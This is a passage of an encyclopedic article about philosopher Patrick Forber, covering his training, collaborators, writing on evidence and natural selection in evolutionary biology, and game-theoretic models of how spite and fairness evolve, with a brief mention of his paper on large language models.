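# Patrick Forber: his career, philosophy of biology and writing on large language models

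## Education, posts and collaborators

Patrick Forber is a professor of philosophy at Tufts University in Massachusetts who specialises in the philosophy of biology. He writes mainly about how biologists test claims about the evolutionary past and about mathematical models of how social behaviour, including harmful behaviour, evolves. He entered the debate about artificial intelligence with one paper, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), which he wrote with Alex Grzankowski and Stephen M. Downes. Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, and some people conclude that this is all they ever do. The three philosophers rejected that conclusion using an analogy from evolutionary biology.

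Forber's official Tufts University profile lists his areas as philosophy of biology, philosophy of science and philosophy of probability, none of which suggests work on large language models. On the university's *Faculty* page, the person with philosophy of AI among their fields is his colleague Jamee Elder.

### Training

Forber earned two bachelor's degrees from the University of California, San Diego, in 2000, a BS in general biology and a BA in philosophy. He then earned an MS in biological sciences in 2005 and a PhD in philosophy in 2006, both at Stanford. His training in both fields probably helps explain why he has published in biology journals such as *Evolution* as well as in philosophy journals.

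His Stanford dissertation, "The Traces of Change: Evidence in Evolutionary Biology", is about how testing and evidential reasoning work in evolutionary biology and ecology. According to Tufts University, he did a significant part of the work for it while visiting the philosophy programme in the Research School of Social Sciences at the Australian National University in Canberra.

Forber's Tufts profile names no supervisor. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith was on his dissertation committee, but Godfrey-Smith's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists him separately from the doctoral students he chiefly advised, so Forber was not his student in the strict sense. Godfrey-Smith taught at Stanford until 2003 and then, until 2005, held a half-time chair in the same Canberra research school that Forber visited. It is a fair guess that the two moves were connected, but the profile gives no dates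 for Forber's visit. By then Godfrey-Smith had also published on two subjects close to Forber's own, biological function and adaptationism (roughly, the habit of explaining organisms' traits as products of natural selection).

Forber published before he had his doctorate. The bibliography in *Patrick Forber*, a page on the Swiss philosophy portal Philosophie.ch, starts with a 2005 article in *Biology and Philosophy* on what natural selection explains. "Nietzsche Was No Darwinian", from 2007, is about the furthest the list gets from the philosophy of science. By 2011 he had returned to the subject of evidence, with a chapter on the difficulty of specifying likelihoods, the probabilities of the observations if a hypothesis is true.

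### Posts at Tufts

The university's profile does not say when Forber joined Tufts. An undated biographical note on Edge, a website where scientists and other scholars write for the public, describes him as an associate professor. Under 2024, Tufts University's *Department Highlights* announces his promotion to full professor and credits his research, teaching, mentoring of students and service to the department. The language-model paper dates from the same year. By November 2026 the faculty page listed Forber as professor and Dilip Ninan, a philosopher of language, as department chair.

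He also has a profile at Boston University's Center for Philosophy and History of Science. The profile, *Patrick Forber*, lists two interests that the Tufts list leaves out. They are confirmation, or when evidence supports a hypothesis, which goes back to his dissertation, and evolutionary game theory, the subject of most of his joint work.

### Selection, fitness and games

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because individuals with some heritable traits leave more offspring than others. For example, suppose some dandelions in a lawn flower high, others flower close to the ground, and seedlings resemble their parents. Weekly mowing cuts off the high flowers before they set seed. After some years, nearly every dandelion in the lawn flowers low, although no individual plant has changed. Heredity is essential to this process. If seedlings did not resemble their parents,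 mowing would still cut down the tall plants every summer, but the mix of plants would stay the same.

Fitness, in this sense, is the expected reproductive success of a type of individual, and has little to do with strength or health. Suppose a low-flowering plant leaves three surviving seedlings on average, a high-flowering plant leaves one, and each generation replaces the last. If the two types start in equal numbers, the low type makes up 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of the next generation and 90 per cent of the one after that. The definition says "expected" because luck also affects how many offspring an individual leaves. A gardener may dig up a low-flowering plant before it seeds and miss a high-flowering one, but neither accident changes the fitness of the type. Fitness is therefore probabilistic, and counting offspring gives a biologist only indirect evidence of it.

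Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how strategies spread when the success of an action depends on what everyone else is doing, as it usually does in social behaviour. For example, two people who meet on a narrow pavement pass smoothly if both keep right or both keep left. If 60 per cent of walkers keep right, someone who keeps right passes smoothly in 60 per cent of meetings, and someone who keeps left does so in only 40 per cent. Keeping right works better, so more people do it, which makes it work better still, until everybody keeps right. Neither habit is better in itself, so the outcome depends on the starting point. If 60 per cent had kept left at first, everybody would have ended up keeping left.

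In biological models, the payoff is fitness and offspring inherit their parents' strategies. In models of human behavior, people may copy or learn strategies instead, but much of the mathematics is the same. A strategy need not involve thought, so even a bacterium can have one.

### Rory Smead and the work on harmful behaviour

Forber's main partner in this work is Rory Smead, a professor of philosophy at Northeastern University in Boston, a few miles from Tufts. Smead wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of California, Irvine, on social interaction and the evolution of learning rules. Brian Skyrms, who is well known for using evolutionary game theory to study signals and social contracts, chaired his committee. Smead moved to Northeastern in 2010, after a year at the London School of Economics.

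Forber and Smead began collaborating soon afterwards. The earliest joint talk listed in Smead's CV, which dates from late 2024, is "Evolution of Spite", given at a Harvard laboratory for developmental studies in 2011. Spite, in the technical sense, is behaviour that harms another and either harms or does not directly benefit the one who does it. It is puzzling because natural selection should eliminate it. Their first joint article appeared in *Evolution* in 2013, and by 2024 they had written thirteen refereed articles together, eight in science journals and five in philosophy journals.

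Forber and Smead wrote eight of the thirteen papers without other coauthors. Smead marks all eight as equal contributions, and each man is listed first on four. The CV doesn't support crediting Smead with the models and Forber with the biology, although their training might suggest that division. It is safer to attribute the positions in these papers to both men.

Forber presented the work in 2013 at the Evolution conference in Snowbird, Utah, and at the Australian National University, where he had worked on his dissertation. He and his collaborator spoke about it to philosophers of science in Chicago in 2014 and to the American Psychological Association in 2015, in a symposium on spitefulness in normal and pathological behaviour. In 2018 they wrote an essay for general readers in *Aeon*, "Punishment Isn't About the Common Good: It's About Spite".

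One of the five articles with further authors is a bargaining model of international climate negotiations, written with Ronald Sandler and John Basl and published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2014. The other four came out between 2018 and 2024 and were co-written with Christoph Riedl, a Northeastern researcher who studies social networks. Their first authors, Michael Foley and Zachary Fulker, were both doctoral students in network science, and Smead sat on both their committees. Three of the four have "dynamic networks" in their titles. In models of this kind, individuals choose how to behave towards a partner, and the pattern of who meets whom also changes, so they can come to interact with a bully less often.

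Forber and Smead have also planned a book, *Vicious: The Social Dynamics of Harm*. When Smead wrote the CV, they had finished the proposal and outline and were working on a draft. Their articles are a better guide to their views than an unfinished draft.

### The Templeton project

The same CV lists an application to the John Templeton Foundation for a grant for a project called "The Emergence and Evolution of Goal-Directed Behavior in Collective Entities". As of 15 October 2024, the foundation had approved it only conditionally, for $500,000 in total. On 10 March 2025, the University of North Carolina, Greensboro, announced that the grant had been awarded, for $600,000. UNCG (2025) called it the largest ever to go to a member of its philosophy department. A second announcement nine days later, UNCG's *Dr. Derek Skillings* (2025), gives the grant number, 63454.

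Derek Skillings, a philosopher at Greensboro, leads the project. The other members are Forber, Smead and Benjamin Allen, a mathematician at Emmanuel College in Boston. Godfrey-Smith, who sat on Forber's committee, was Skillings's primary advisor.

The research concerns things that seem to pursue goals but consist of many separate organisms. UNCG mentions ant colonies, corals and societies. The philosophy news site Daily Nous emphasized holobionts, which are hosts together with everything that lives in and on them. Its article *Three Philosophers & a Mathematician Join Together to Study Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) gives coral reefs and lichens as the traditional examples and adds that some people would count human beings. Skillings told his interviewer that biologists used to regard such partnerships as exceptions in nature and now suspect they are nearly universal. The funding lasts three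 years and pays for research and workshops, with a conference planned for the summer of 2025.

Several Daily Nous readers complained in the comments that a team studying living things had no biologist. Skillings replied, somewhat sarcastically, that the principal investigator had a doctorate, publications and an appointment in biology. Forber also has graduate training in biology from his master's degree at Stanford.

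The project changes Forber's question more than his method. His papers with Smead are mostly about what individuals do to one another, whereas this project is about when a group of individuals behaves enough like a single agent that it makes sense to talk about its goals.

### Epstein, Downes and Grzankowski

Three other co-authors come from different parts of philosophy. Brian Epstein, a colleague at Tufts who became a full professor there in 2026, works on metaphysics, the philosophy of social science and the philosophy of language. In 2013 he and Forber published "The Perils of Tweaking" in *Synthese*, an article on using large-scale data to set the parameters of complex simulation models. The article is relevant to Forber's other work because anyone who builds evolutionary models must also decide which parameter values to use and what would justify them.

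Stephen M. Downes is a philosopher of science at the University of Utah, not the Canadian Stephen Downes who writes about education and online learning. Alex Grzankowski is a philosopher of mind in London. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists the paper on language models under Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, in that order. As with the Smead papers, the argument belongs to all three, including the biological analogy, even though that analogy suits Forber's background. Forber is not committed to claims in papers that Downes and Grzankowski have written without him.

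Forber and Downes have continued to work together. PhilPeople's *Tufts University Department of Philosophy* page lists their paper with Joshua Shepherd, "Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency", as forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*. Two people have joint agency when they carry a table together, but not when each just happens to push it the same way. The paper's title suggests a subject close to that of the Templeton project and some way from language models.

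## How evolutionary hypotheses are tested and what selection explains

In most of his single-author papers, Forber asks how biologists can tell whether natural selection produced a trait and what selection would explain if it did. His dissertation was also about the first question.

### The complaint about adaptive stories

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked what they called the adaptationist programme. They complained that their colleagues would divide an organism into traits, think of a use for each one and accept the story if it sounded plausible. They said that when a story failed, their colleagues tried another of the same kind. In *Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins report the charge that parts of evolutionary thinking were turning into "just-so stories", like Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots. According to Gould and Lewontin,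 few biologists seriously considered other kinds of explanation or demanded proof that met scientific standards.

Gould and Lewontin took the word "spandrel" from architecture, where it refers to the tapering triangular surfaces between the round arches that support a dome. These surfaces come automatically with the arches, though in St Mark's in Venice their mosaics are so fine that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around them. In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of selection on something else. For example, selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and blood is red because haemoglobin is red. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins consider the word a poor label for the long list of influences on evolution that Gould and Lewontin had in mind. One of these is drift, in which a population changes because one type leaves more offspring by chance, without being any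 fitter.

Forber edited a special issue of *Biology and Philosophy* for the article's thirtieth anniversary in 2009. His own contribution drew a general lesson about evidence instead of joining the usual argument over how much of nature selection has shaped. Data about the past are limited, so observations may not discriminate between rival hypotheses, a problem Forber calls contrast failure. Suppose a biologist finds only low-flowering dandelions in a lawn. Mowing could have selected for them, but the whole population may also descend from a few plants that happened to flower low. If the lawn would look the same either way, its appearance supports neither explanation over the other.

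Philosophers have long discussed a more drastic problem, underdetermination, which in its strongest form is the claim that rival theories can fit all possible evidence equally well. Contrast failure concerns particular observations, and better ones may resolve it. For instance, the biologist could look for dandelions of the same ancestry in an unmown meadow next door. Forber used a 1960 study of the grasshopper *Moraba scurra* by Lewontin and M. J. D. White to show how contrast failure arises in working science. They had tried to estimate an adaptive landscape, a kind of map that assigns an average fitness to each possible make-up of a population.

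### Likelihoods and background assumptions

One way to define discriminating evidence exactly is to compare likelihoods, the probabilities of the data under each hypothesis. The philosopher Elliott Sober defended this approach in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), which Brigandt, in *Critical Notice*, describes as a study of scientific inference, not a collection of facts in favour of evolution. According to the law of likelihood, data D favour hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 if P(D | H1) is greater than P(D | H2), and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. On this account, contrast failure occurs when the ratio is 1.

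The law appeals to people who think evidence should be objective, because a likelihood ratio can be calculated without deciding how probable the hypotheses were before seeing the data. A Bayesian must make that decision to calculate how probable a hypothesis is given the data, and reasonable people may disagree about it.

In the chapter *Modeling scientific evidence* (2010; in print 2011), Forber replied that likelihoods have a problem of their own. He accepted that a theory of evidence should capture how evidence is objective, which requires that the probabilities rest on the right foundation and that scientists can specify them from the hypotheses and the data. He found the second requirement especially hard to meet, and concluded that this difficulty undermines the law of likelihood as an account of objective evidence.

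The same data can favour selection or drift depending on what a biologist assumes about past population size, as an example with invented numbers shows. Every dandelion in the lawn flowers low. One biologist assumes that the population has always been fairly large, and calculates that the data have a probability of 0.6 under selection and 0.2 under drift, so they favour selection 3 to 1. A colleague thinks the lawn held only a few plants for most of its history. Chance easily makes a small population uniform, so on this assumption the probability under drift rises to 0.8. If the probability under selection stays at 0.6, the data now favour drift 4 to 3. Both biologists calculate correctly from the same data, but they disagree about an auxiliary assumption, which is one that belongs to neither hypothesis but that both need in order to yield a probability.

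Population size also complicates real tests. In a 1991 paper that Forber cites, John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared one gene across three species of fruit fly. Seven of the 24 fixed differences between species (29 per cent) altered the gene's protein, compared with 2 of the 44 variations within species (5 per cent). If none of these changes affected fitness, the two shares should be about equal, so the higher share between species suggested that selection had favoured some of the changes.

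In 2002 Adam Eyre-Walker, whom Forber also cites, showed that a growing population can produce such an excess without any beneficial mutations. While the population is small, slightly harmful changes can spread to every member by chance and become fixed differences. Once the population has grown, selection keeps new changes of this sort rare, so few of them show up as variation within the species.

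Sober's long-standing answer is that biologists need independent evidence for their auxiliary assumptions. When they have it, the ratio no longer depends on which assumptions they prefer. This works well for a population that someone can sample, but for one that lived a million years ago, evidence about its size may be as scarce as evidence about selection. Forber's paper with Brian Epstein, "The Perils of Tweaking", discusses the related problem that parameters adjusted to fit one set of data may fit no others.

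### Which rivals count

A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses someone has thought to include. In 2009 Forber pointed out that the philosopher Derek Turner relied on the notion of a "genuine rival" without explaining what makes a rival genuine. A year later, in "Confirmation and Explaining How Possible", Forber offered his own criteria and linked the question to how-possibly explanation.

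A how-possibly explanation shows how something could have happened, without establishing that it did. The paper *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* distinguishes removing an apparent impossibility from offering a potential account of how the thing happened. For example, someone who knows that lizards cannot swim across an ocean may think it impossible for them to have reached a remote island. A biologist can remove this apparent impossibility by pointing out that storms wash mats of vegetation out to sea, sometimes with animals on board. The biologist might also offer potential accounts by describing several routes the lizards could have taken.

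Many philosophers regard explanations of this kind as unfinished. Pearson (2018) attributes to David Resnik the view that they are inherently incomplete but useful for setting a research agenda. According to what appears to be Resnik's own abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, a how-possibly explanation can become a how-actually explanation with enough empirical support. On that view, the two kinds of explanation would differ in how much evidence supports them.

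Pearson cites Forber for the contrary view that how-possibly explanations can be complete. This view goes back to the philosopher of history William Dray. The lizard case makes it plausible, because rafting fully explains how lizards could have reached the island, even if these particular lizards came on a ship.

In his account of biological possibility, Forber distinguishes global limits, which apply to evolving populations in general, from local limits, which depend on the particular case. These limits affect testing because they help determine which hypotheses are genuine rivals. If a calculation shows that drift could not have made a large population uniform in the time available, a biologist need not weigh drift against selection. Mathematical work can therefore change a test without new observations. Thomas Reydon published a comment on the account, and Forber answered it in *Conjecture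 and explanation* (2011).

In *Reconceiving Eliminative Inference* (2011), Forber defended a role in science for both deductively ruling out rival hypotheses and weighing them by probability. Many philosophers think deductive elimination has little place in modern science, because most scientific evidence is statistical and usually makes a hypothesis less probable without making it impossible. Forber argued that elimination helps to frame a testing problem, and so fixes the context in which scientists then evaluate the statistical evidence. His examples came from molecular evolutionary biology.

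The lawn gives a simpler example. Perhaps the dandelions flower low only because mowing stunts them, not because of their genes. If so, seedlings grown in unmown pots should flower high. If they flower low, the biologist can rule out that explanation, which leaves selection and drift. The experiment can't distinguish between those two, but the biologist now knows which likelihoods to compare.

The usual objection is that elimination is only as good as the list of hypotheses it starts from. UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a talk, describes the worry that the method just shifts the problem to constructing that list. It adds that unforeseen alternatives have defeated historically influential eliminative arguments. Forber knew the objection well. He had written in 2008 about Kyle Stanford, who made such unconceived alternatives a central problem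 for philosophy of science, and Stanford commented on drafts of the 2011 paper. Forber's version is less vulnerable than Holmes's because it does not treat the last remaining hypothesis as certain. An incomplete list can still mislead, though. If an unnoticed third hypothesis gave the dandelion data a probability of 0.9, the data would support it more than either selection or drift, but the ratio of 3 to 1 between those two would not reveal this.

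### Sober and Neander on what selection explains

Philosophers disagree about what selection explains, even when biologists have established that it made a trait common. In the 1980s Sober compared selection to a school that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the classroom can read at that level, but not why any particular child can, because no child learned to read by taking it. He argued that selection likewise explains a population's composition, but not why an individual has its traits. Philosophers call this the negative view.

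Karen Neander replied in 1988 that selection does more than sort finished types. Complex traits evolve in steps, and selection for one step affects the chances of the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second mutation is useful only in plants that have a first, and that it arises in one plant in a million per generation. If ten plants carry the first mutation, the second has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing among them in a given generation. If selection has spread the first mutation to a million plants, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Selection did not cause the second mutation in any plant, but it helps to explain why the combination arose. Neander concluded that it also helps to explain why individuals have the traits they do.

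Sober answered in 1995 with an argument that Birch (2012) sets out in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*. Imagine organisms with one parent each, in which selection favours type G over type B. A G organism has two offspring, both G, and a B organism has none. If selection had favoured B instead, the parent of any one of these offspring would have had either no offspring or the same ones with the same traits. That offspring would therefore still have been G or would never have existed, but it would not have been B. Sober inferred that selection does not explain why it is G rather than B. He compared this to a diner whose sweet tooth explains why a dessert is on the table, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

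Joel Pust noticed that the argument also needs the premise that this very organism could not have had a different parent. Otherwise it might have existed as the B offspring of another organism. Birch lists Forber among the philosophers who have discussed this premise. It has understandably attracted criticism, because biologists have no experiment that would show whether an organism with different parents would still have been the same organism.

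In "On the Explanatory Roles of Natural Selection" (2005), Forber argues that the dispute confuses two issues. The first is what part selection plays in the origin of traits, which evolutionary theory can settle. Forber distinguishes traits affected by a single factor from traits affected by several, and argues that selection can, under certain conditions, help to explain how a trait originates. This is close to Neander's position. Her stepwise argument also needs more than one factor, because a trait that depends on one mutation has no earlier step for selection to spread. The second issue is whether selection also explains why an individual has its traits, and the answer depends on assumptions from outside science. Some later writers count Forber among those who think selection does explain this. He is more guarded in his own summary of the paper, where he presents the philosophical commitments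 on this second issue as something to assess separately.

Birch later granted the premise about parents but attacked Sober's test of relevance, which is whether the individual would have had the other trait if selection had gone the other way. Suppose leaves on the line in London and a strike in Paris each prevent a traveller from reaching Paris. Both belong in the explanation, but Sober's test excludes both because removing either one alone would not get the traveller there. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, a later defence of the negative view, rejects this objection along with the older ones. McLoone (2022), in *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope*, describes the debates as ongoing and lists the origin of new traits separately from the traits of individuals, much as Forber had recommended.

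### Function and history

Neander was also a leading defender of the historical account of biological function, on which a thing's function is what it was selected or designed to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful to doctors, who listen to it, but only pumping is the heart's function. Hearts that pumped well helped past animals survive and reproduce, which is partly why animals have hearts today. No animal left more offspring because its heart was audible. If Sober is right, this history does not explain why any one person has a heart, but it can still explain why hearts are common, and that may be all the account needs.

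The biologist George Williams had already urged restraint in 1966, writing that an effect is not a function unless it is "clearly produced by design and not by chance". By design he meant the work of natural selection. *Adaptation*, a chapter in a Cambridge companion, examines this passage closely. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) define an adaptation by past selection, so an organ such as the appendix can be an adaptation even if it is no longer useful.

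The main alternative comes from Robert Cummins, who argued in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. A physiologist can discover this contribution without knowing the part's evolutionary history. But a badly diseased heart contributes nothing to circulation, and people still say that its function is to pump and that it is failing to do so. The historical account explains this easily, since disease cannot change what selection favoured in the past.

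In a standard objection to the historical account, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person. The copy's heart pumps blood as well as anyone's, but the copy has no ancestors and no history of selection, so on the historical account its heart has no function. Many people find that hard to believe. Defenders such as Neander accept the result. They say they are explaining what biologists mean by function, and biologists study organisms that have ancestors. They give little weight to intuitions about an imaginary creature when the theory makes sense of real hearts, including diseased ones.

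Forber contributed to this literature with "Contemporary Teleology", which Philosophie.ch lists as a chapter in the 2020 Oxford volume *Teleology. A History*. Teleology is explanation by purposes or goals, and the historical account of function lets biologists talk about purposes without supposing that anyone had them in mind. The chapter's topic alone does not show which account of function Forber prefers, though he and two co-authors later used function to classify language models.

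If function depends on past selection, claims about function are also open to contrast failure. This hardly matters for the heart, because it is hard to imagine how it could have evolved except through selection for pumping. The human chin is a harder case, because biologists still disagree about whether selection favoured it or whether it is a by-product of changes elsewhere in the face. Until they can tell, they cannot say whether it has a function.

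## How spite, fairness and cooperation can evolve

It is hard to see how selection could favour spite, whereas the advantage of a heart that pumps well is obvious. According to a Boston legend, a soldier came home from the Civil War to find that his brother had built on more than his share of their inherited land. The soldier took revenge by building an impractical house on the sliver that remained. Forber photographed the house for *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, an online post about one of his papers with Rory Smead.

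Most evolutionary game theorists have studied helping. Forber and Smead argue that harmful behaviour is an evolutionary force in its own right. In their models, spite can spread even though it harms the spiteful individual, and it can then change which other behaviours succeed, including some that look moral.

Spite can spread because selection depends on relative success. An animal that gives up one offspring to deprive a rival of five gains on that rival. Spiteful animals lose this advantage if they harm one another as often as they harm everyone else. Spite therefore needs negative assortment, which means that individuals meet unlike types more often than they would by chance. Suppose each individual meets a different type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. A spiteful act that reduces the actor's offspring by c and the victim's by h can then spread if r > c/h. The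 biologist W. D. Hamilton derived a version of this rule in 1970.

### The ultimatum game

*The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead 2014) applies this idea to the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide something valuable, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about the payoff should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. In experiments, however, people often offer half and reject small offers. Researchers often link this behaviour to altruism, because someone who rejects a small offer gives up a share to uphold a norm of fairness that benefits others.

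Forber and Smead simplified the game so that a proposer either offers half or demands a larger share, d. In their main example, d is 0.9, which leaves the responder 0.1. The four possible strategies are here called takers, spiteful players, easy riders and enforcers. The table shows what each strategy earns against the others when a pair plays twice, once in each role.

| Strategy | Offer made | Response to a small offer | Against a taker | Against a spiteful player | Against an easy rider | Against an enforcer |
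|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker | 0.1 | accepts | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Spiteful player | 0.1 | rejects | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Easy rider | 0.5 | accepts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Enforcer | 0.5 | rejects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Strategies spread according to the replicator dynamics, a rule by which a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when it is below:

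dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, Fᵢ is its fitness and F̄ is the population's average fitness. For their simulations, Forber and Smead used a step-by-step version, in which a strategy's next share is xᵢFᵢ/F̄. Suppose 60 per cent of players are takers, 40 per cent are easy riders and players meet at random. Takers earn 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.16 on average, easy riders earn 0.76, and the population average is 1. In the next step, takers make up 0.6 × 1.16/1, or 69.6 per cent.

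With random meetings, about 71 per cent of simulated populations ended up with only takers. The rest became mixtures of easy riders and enforcers in which every offer is fair. Since nobody in these mixtures makes a small offer, enforcers have nothing to reject and do no better than easy riders. The number of enforcers can then drift down until takers can invade.

### Fair offers among spiteful players

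Negative assortment can let spiteful players do better than takers. When a spiteful player is rare, almost everyone it meets is a taker, so it earns 0.9. A taker earns 1 from another taker but only 0.1 from a spiteful player, whom it now meets with probability of about r. Its average is therefore 1 − 0.9r, which falls below 0.9 once r exceeds 1/9. The general rule gives the same threshold, because a responder who rejects the small offer loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9.

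Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations, from random starting populations, at each of several levels of negative assortment. These are some of their results, rounded to the nearest per cent:

| r | All takers | Easy riders and enforcers | Spiteful players and easy riders | Average share of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
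| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

At r = 0.15, populations of takers have disappeared and the average share of fair offers has doubled. Most populations are now stable mixtures of about 54 per cent spiteful players and 46 per cent easy riders. Easy riders survive because spiteful players accept their offers of half. A responder who rejected half would lose as much as the proposer and so gain no relative advantage. Easy riders also accept the small offers that spiteful players make. An easy rider therefore earns 0.6 from each spiteful player it meets, more than any other strategy does, while two spiteful players earn nothing from each other.

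Stronger negative assortment can make fair offers less common, because spiteful players make up about 74 per cent of the mixed populations at r = 0.30. Spiteful players also keep rejecting one another's offers, so members of the mixed population earn only about 0.76 on average at r = 0.15, compared with 1 when takers play takers.

When Forber and Smead added a low rate of random mutation, populations of easy riders and enforcers were no longer stable. With random meetings, nearly everyone became a taker. At r = 0.15, every population ended near the mixture of spiteful players and easy riders, and about 47 per cent of offers were fair. Under these conditions, only spite could keep fair offers common. Positive assortment, which helps altruism to evolve, had almost no effect on the outcome of the original game. Takers do well against each other, so meeting more often doesn't hurt them.

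Forber and Smead distinguish this spite from punishment. An enforcer rejects small offers in a population where everyone else makes fair ones, so it is natural to describe the rejection as punishment for breaking a norm. Spiteful players make small offers themselves, and such offers are common in their populations, so they have no norm to enforce. Forber and Smead suggest that punishment may nevertheless have grown out of spite, if individuals who already harmed others came to direct the harm at rule-breakers. They also claim that if morality has its roots in fairness, antisocial behaviour may have played a part in its origin.

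The model provides a how-possibly explanation, showing that fair offers can become common without altruism or a norm of fairness. It had no human subjects, so it cannot show that human fairness arose this way. In Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds*, Forber said only that fairness could have been a way of "handling these anti-social types".

Whether this happened depends partly on whether early humans met unlike types often enough. Small groups produce some of this negative assortment automatically, because nobody can meet themselves. That effect alone lets spite invade only in groups of up to nine with a 90–10 split, or up to 99 with a 99–1 split. Forber and Smead point out that dealings with outsiders might add more negative assortment.

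They also acknowledge that a fixed r will not suit every mechanism. It fits particularly poorly when spite is rare. At r = 0.15, if one player in a hundred is spiteful, every taker still meets that player in about 16 per cent of encounters, so the spiteful player would need about sixteen times as many encounters as anyone else.

Experiments give the model partial support. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) compared people's choices in the ultimatum game with their choices in a dictator game, in which one person divides the money and the other has no say. Some of the people who rejected low offers were fair as dictators, but others appeared to be spiteful, so spiteful rejection isn't just an artefact of the model. However, the experimenters found both sorts of people together, whereas none of the model's stable outcomes without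 mutation contains both enforcers and spiteful players.

### When larger benefits favour spite

The same year, Forber and Smead showed in *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior* (2014) that raising the benefits of helping can make helping less likely to evolve. They used a game called the prisoner's delight. Unlike the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, this game makes cooperating better whatever the other player does, so cooperation ought to evolve easily.

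Anyone who meets a helper receives a benefit b, and anyone who meets a spiteful individual receives only 1. Helpers lose nothing by helping, but a spiteful individual loses an amount a by withholding the benefit. Suppose a is 0.1 and one member of a population of 25 is spiteful. It meets only helpers, so it ends up with b − 0.1. Each helper can meet 23 other helpers or the spiteful individual. The spiteful individual does worse than the average helper when b is 2 (1.9 against about 1.96) but better when b is 5 (4.9 against about 4.83).

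In a population of N individuals, selection favours spite whenever b > a(N − 1) + 1. If a is 0.1, the threshold for b is 3.4 in a population of 25 and 10.9 in a population of 100, so spite is favoured most easily in small populations. Forber and Smead call this the spite effect. A helper cannot receive its own help, so helpers receive slightly less help than spiteful individuals do, and a larger benefit makes that difference matter more.

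Spite also gains from what Forber and Smead call the nearly neutral effect. As b grows, the cost of spite becomes a smaller fraction of everyone's payoff, so selection between the two types weakens and chance matters more. Even when they removed the negative assortment, so that selection always favoured helping, the share of simulated populations in which spite took over rose with b and approached one half.

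Later philosophers asked whether the paradox depends on payoffs that simply add up. In *The evolution of cooperation in finite populations with synergistic payoffs* (2019), Rafael Ventura let the benefit vary with the number of helpers. Heydon, in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (2023), instead changed what happens when two individuals of the same type meet. In one model, two spiteful individuals pay an extra cost, perhaps because they fight. In the other, two helpers gain an extra benefit, as hunters might by killing larger prey together.

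Heydon describes both changes as partial solutions, and her formulas show that they protect helpers in different ways. In a population of 100, with b at 26 and a at 0.1, the original model favours spite however many spiteful individuals there are. If two spiteful individuals who meet each lose an extra 1, selection favours spite only while there are 16 or fewer of them. A lone spiteful individual has no other to meet, so the extra loss stops spite from taking over but not from getting started. An extra benefit of 1 for pairs of helpers keeps a lone spiteful individual from spreading, but selection still favours spite once 16 or fewer helpers remain. Neither change removes the nearly neutral effect, so chance still plays a large part when benefits are very large.

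### Choosing whom to harm

The models described so far fix who meets whom. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) let simulated individuals learn whom to visit. Most of their simulations had 50 individuals, who began with no preferences and played the prisoner's delight for a million rounds. Each individual visited one other per round and became more likely to return to partners with whom it had received high payoffs. Occasionally, individuals copied the strategy of someone with a higher payoff per encounter.

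Spite took over whenever the harm it did was large enough compared with its cost. Everyone learned to visit individuals who were not spiteful, whom the team called social. Spiteful individuals therefore met mostly social ones, while social individuals met both types. In a simplified mathematical version, spite should spread from a single individual to the whole population if the harm is more than three times the cost. This can happen even when individuals meet their own type more often than chance on average, so the r > c/h rule does not apply to such networks.

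Spite died out when individuals copied those with the highest total payoff instead of the highest payoff per encounter, presumably because popular social individuals have more encounters. This seriously limits the model's use in biology, since an animal's number of offspring may depend on the total food it gathers rather than the amount per encounter. A version closer to biological reproduction still produced spite, but less reliably.

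### Wolves, dolphins and joint agency

Cooperation in these models requires no thought, which raises the question of what is special about people who deliberately act together. Many philosophers reserve joint agency for individuals with sophisticated shared intentions, which would probably limit it to humans. In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) reject this "bright line". They argue that the necessary mental capacities evolved gradually, and that other animals should have some of them.

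Their main examples are animals that hunt in groups. A pack of wolves may be cooperating, or each wolf may just be joining a hunt that could get it a meal. When wolves hunt elk, the evidence points towards the second explanation. In *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012) studied hunts in Yellowstone National Park and found that success stopped rising once a group had about four wolves. In larger groups, individual wolves made less effort. The drop was steeper for wolves without pups to feed and for dangerous tasks such as grabbing the prey, which suggests that wolves were letting others take the risks.

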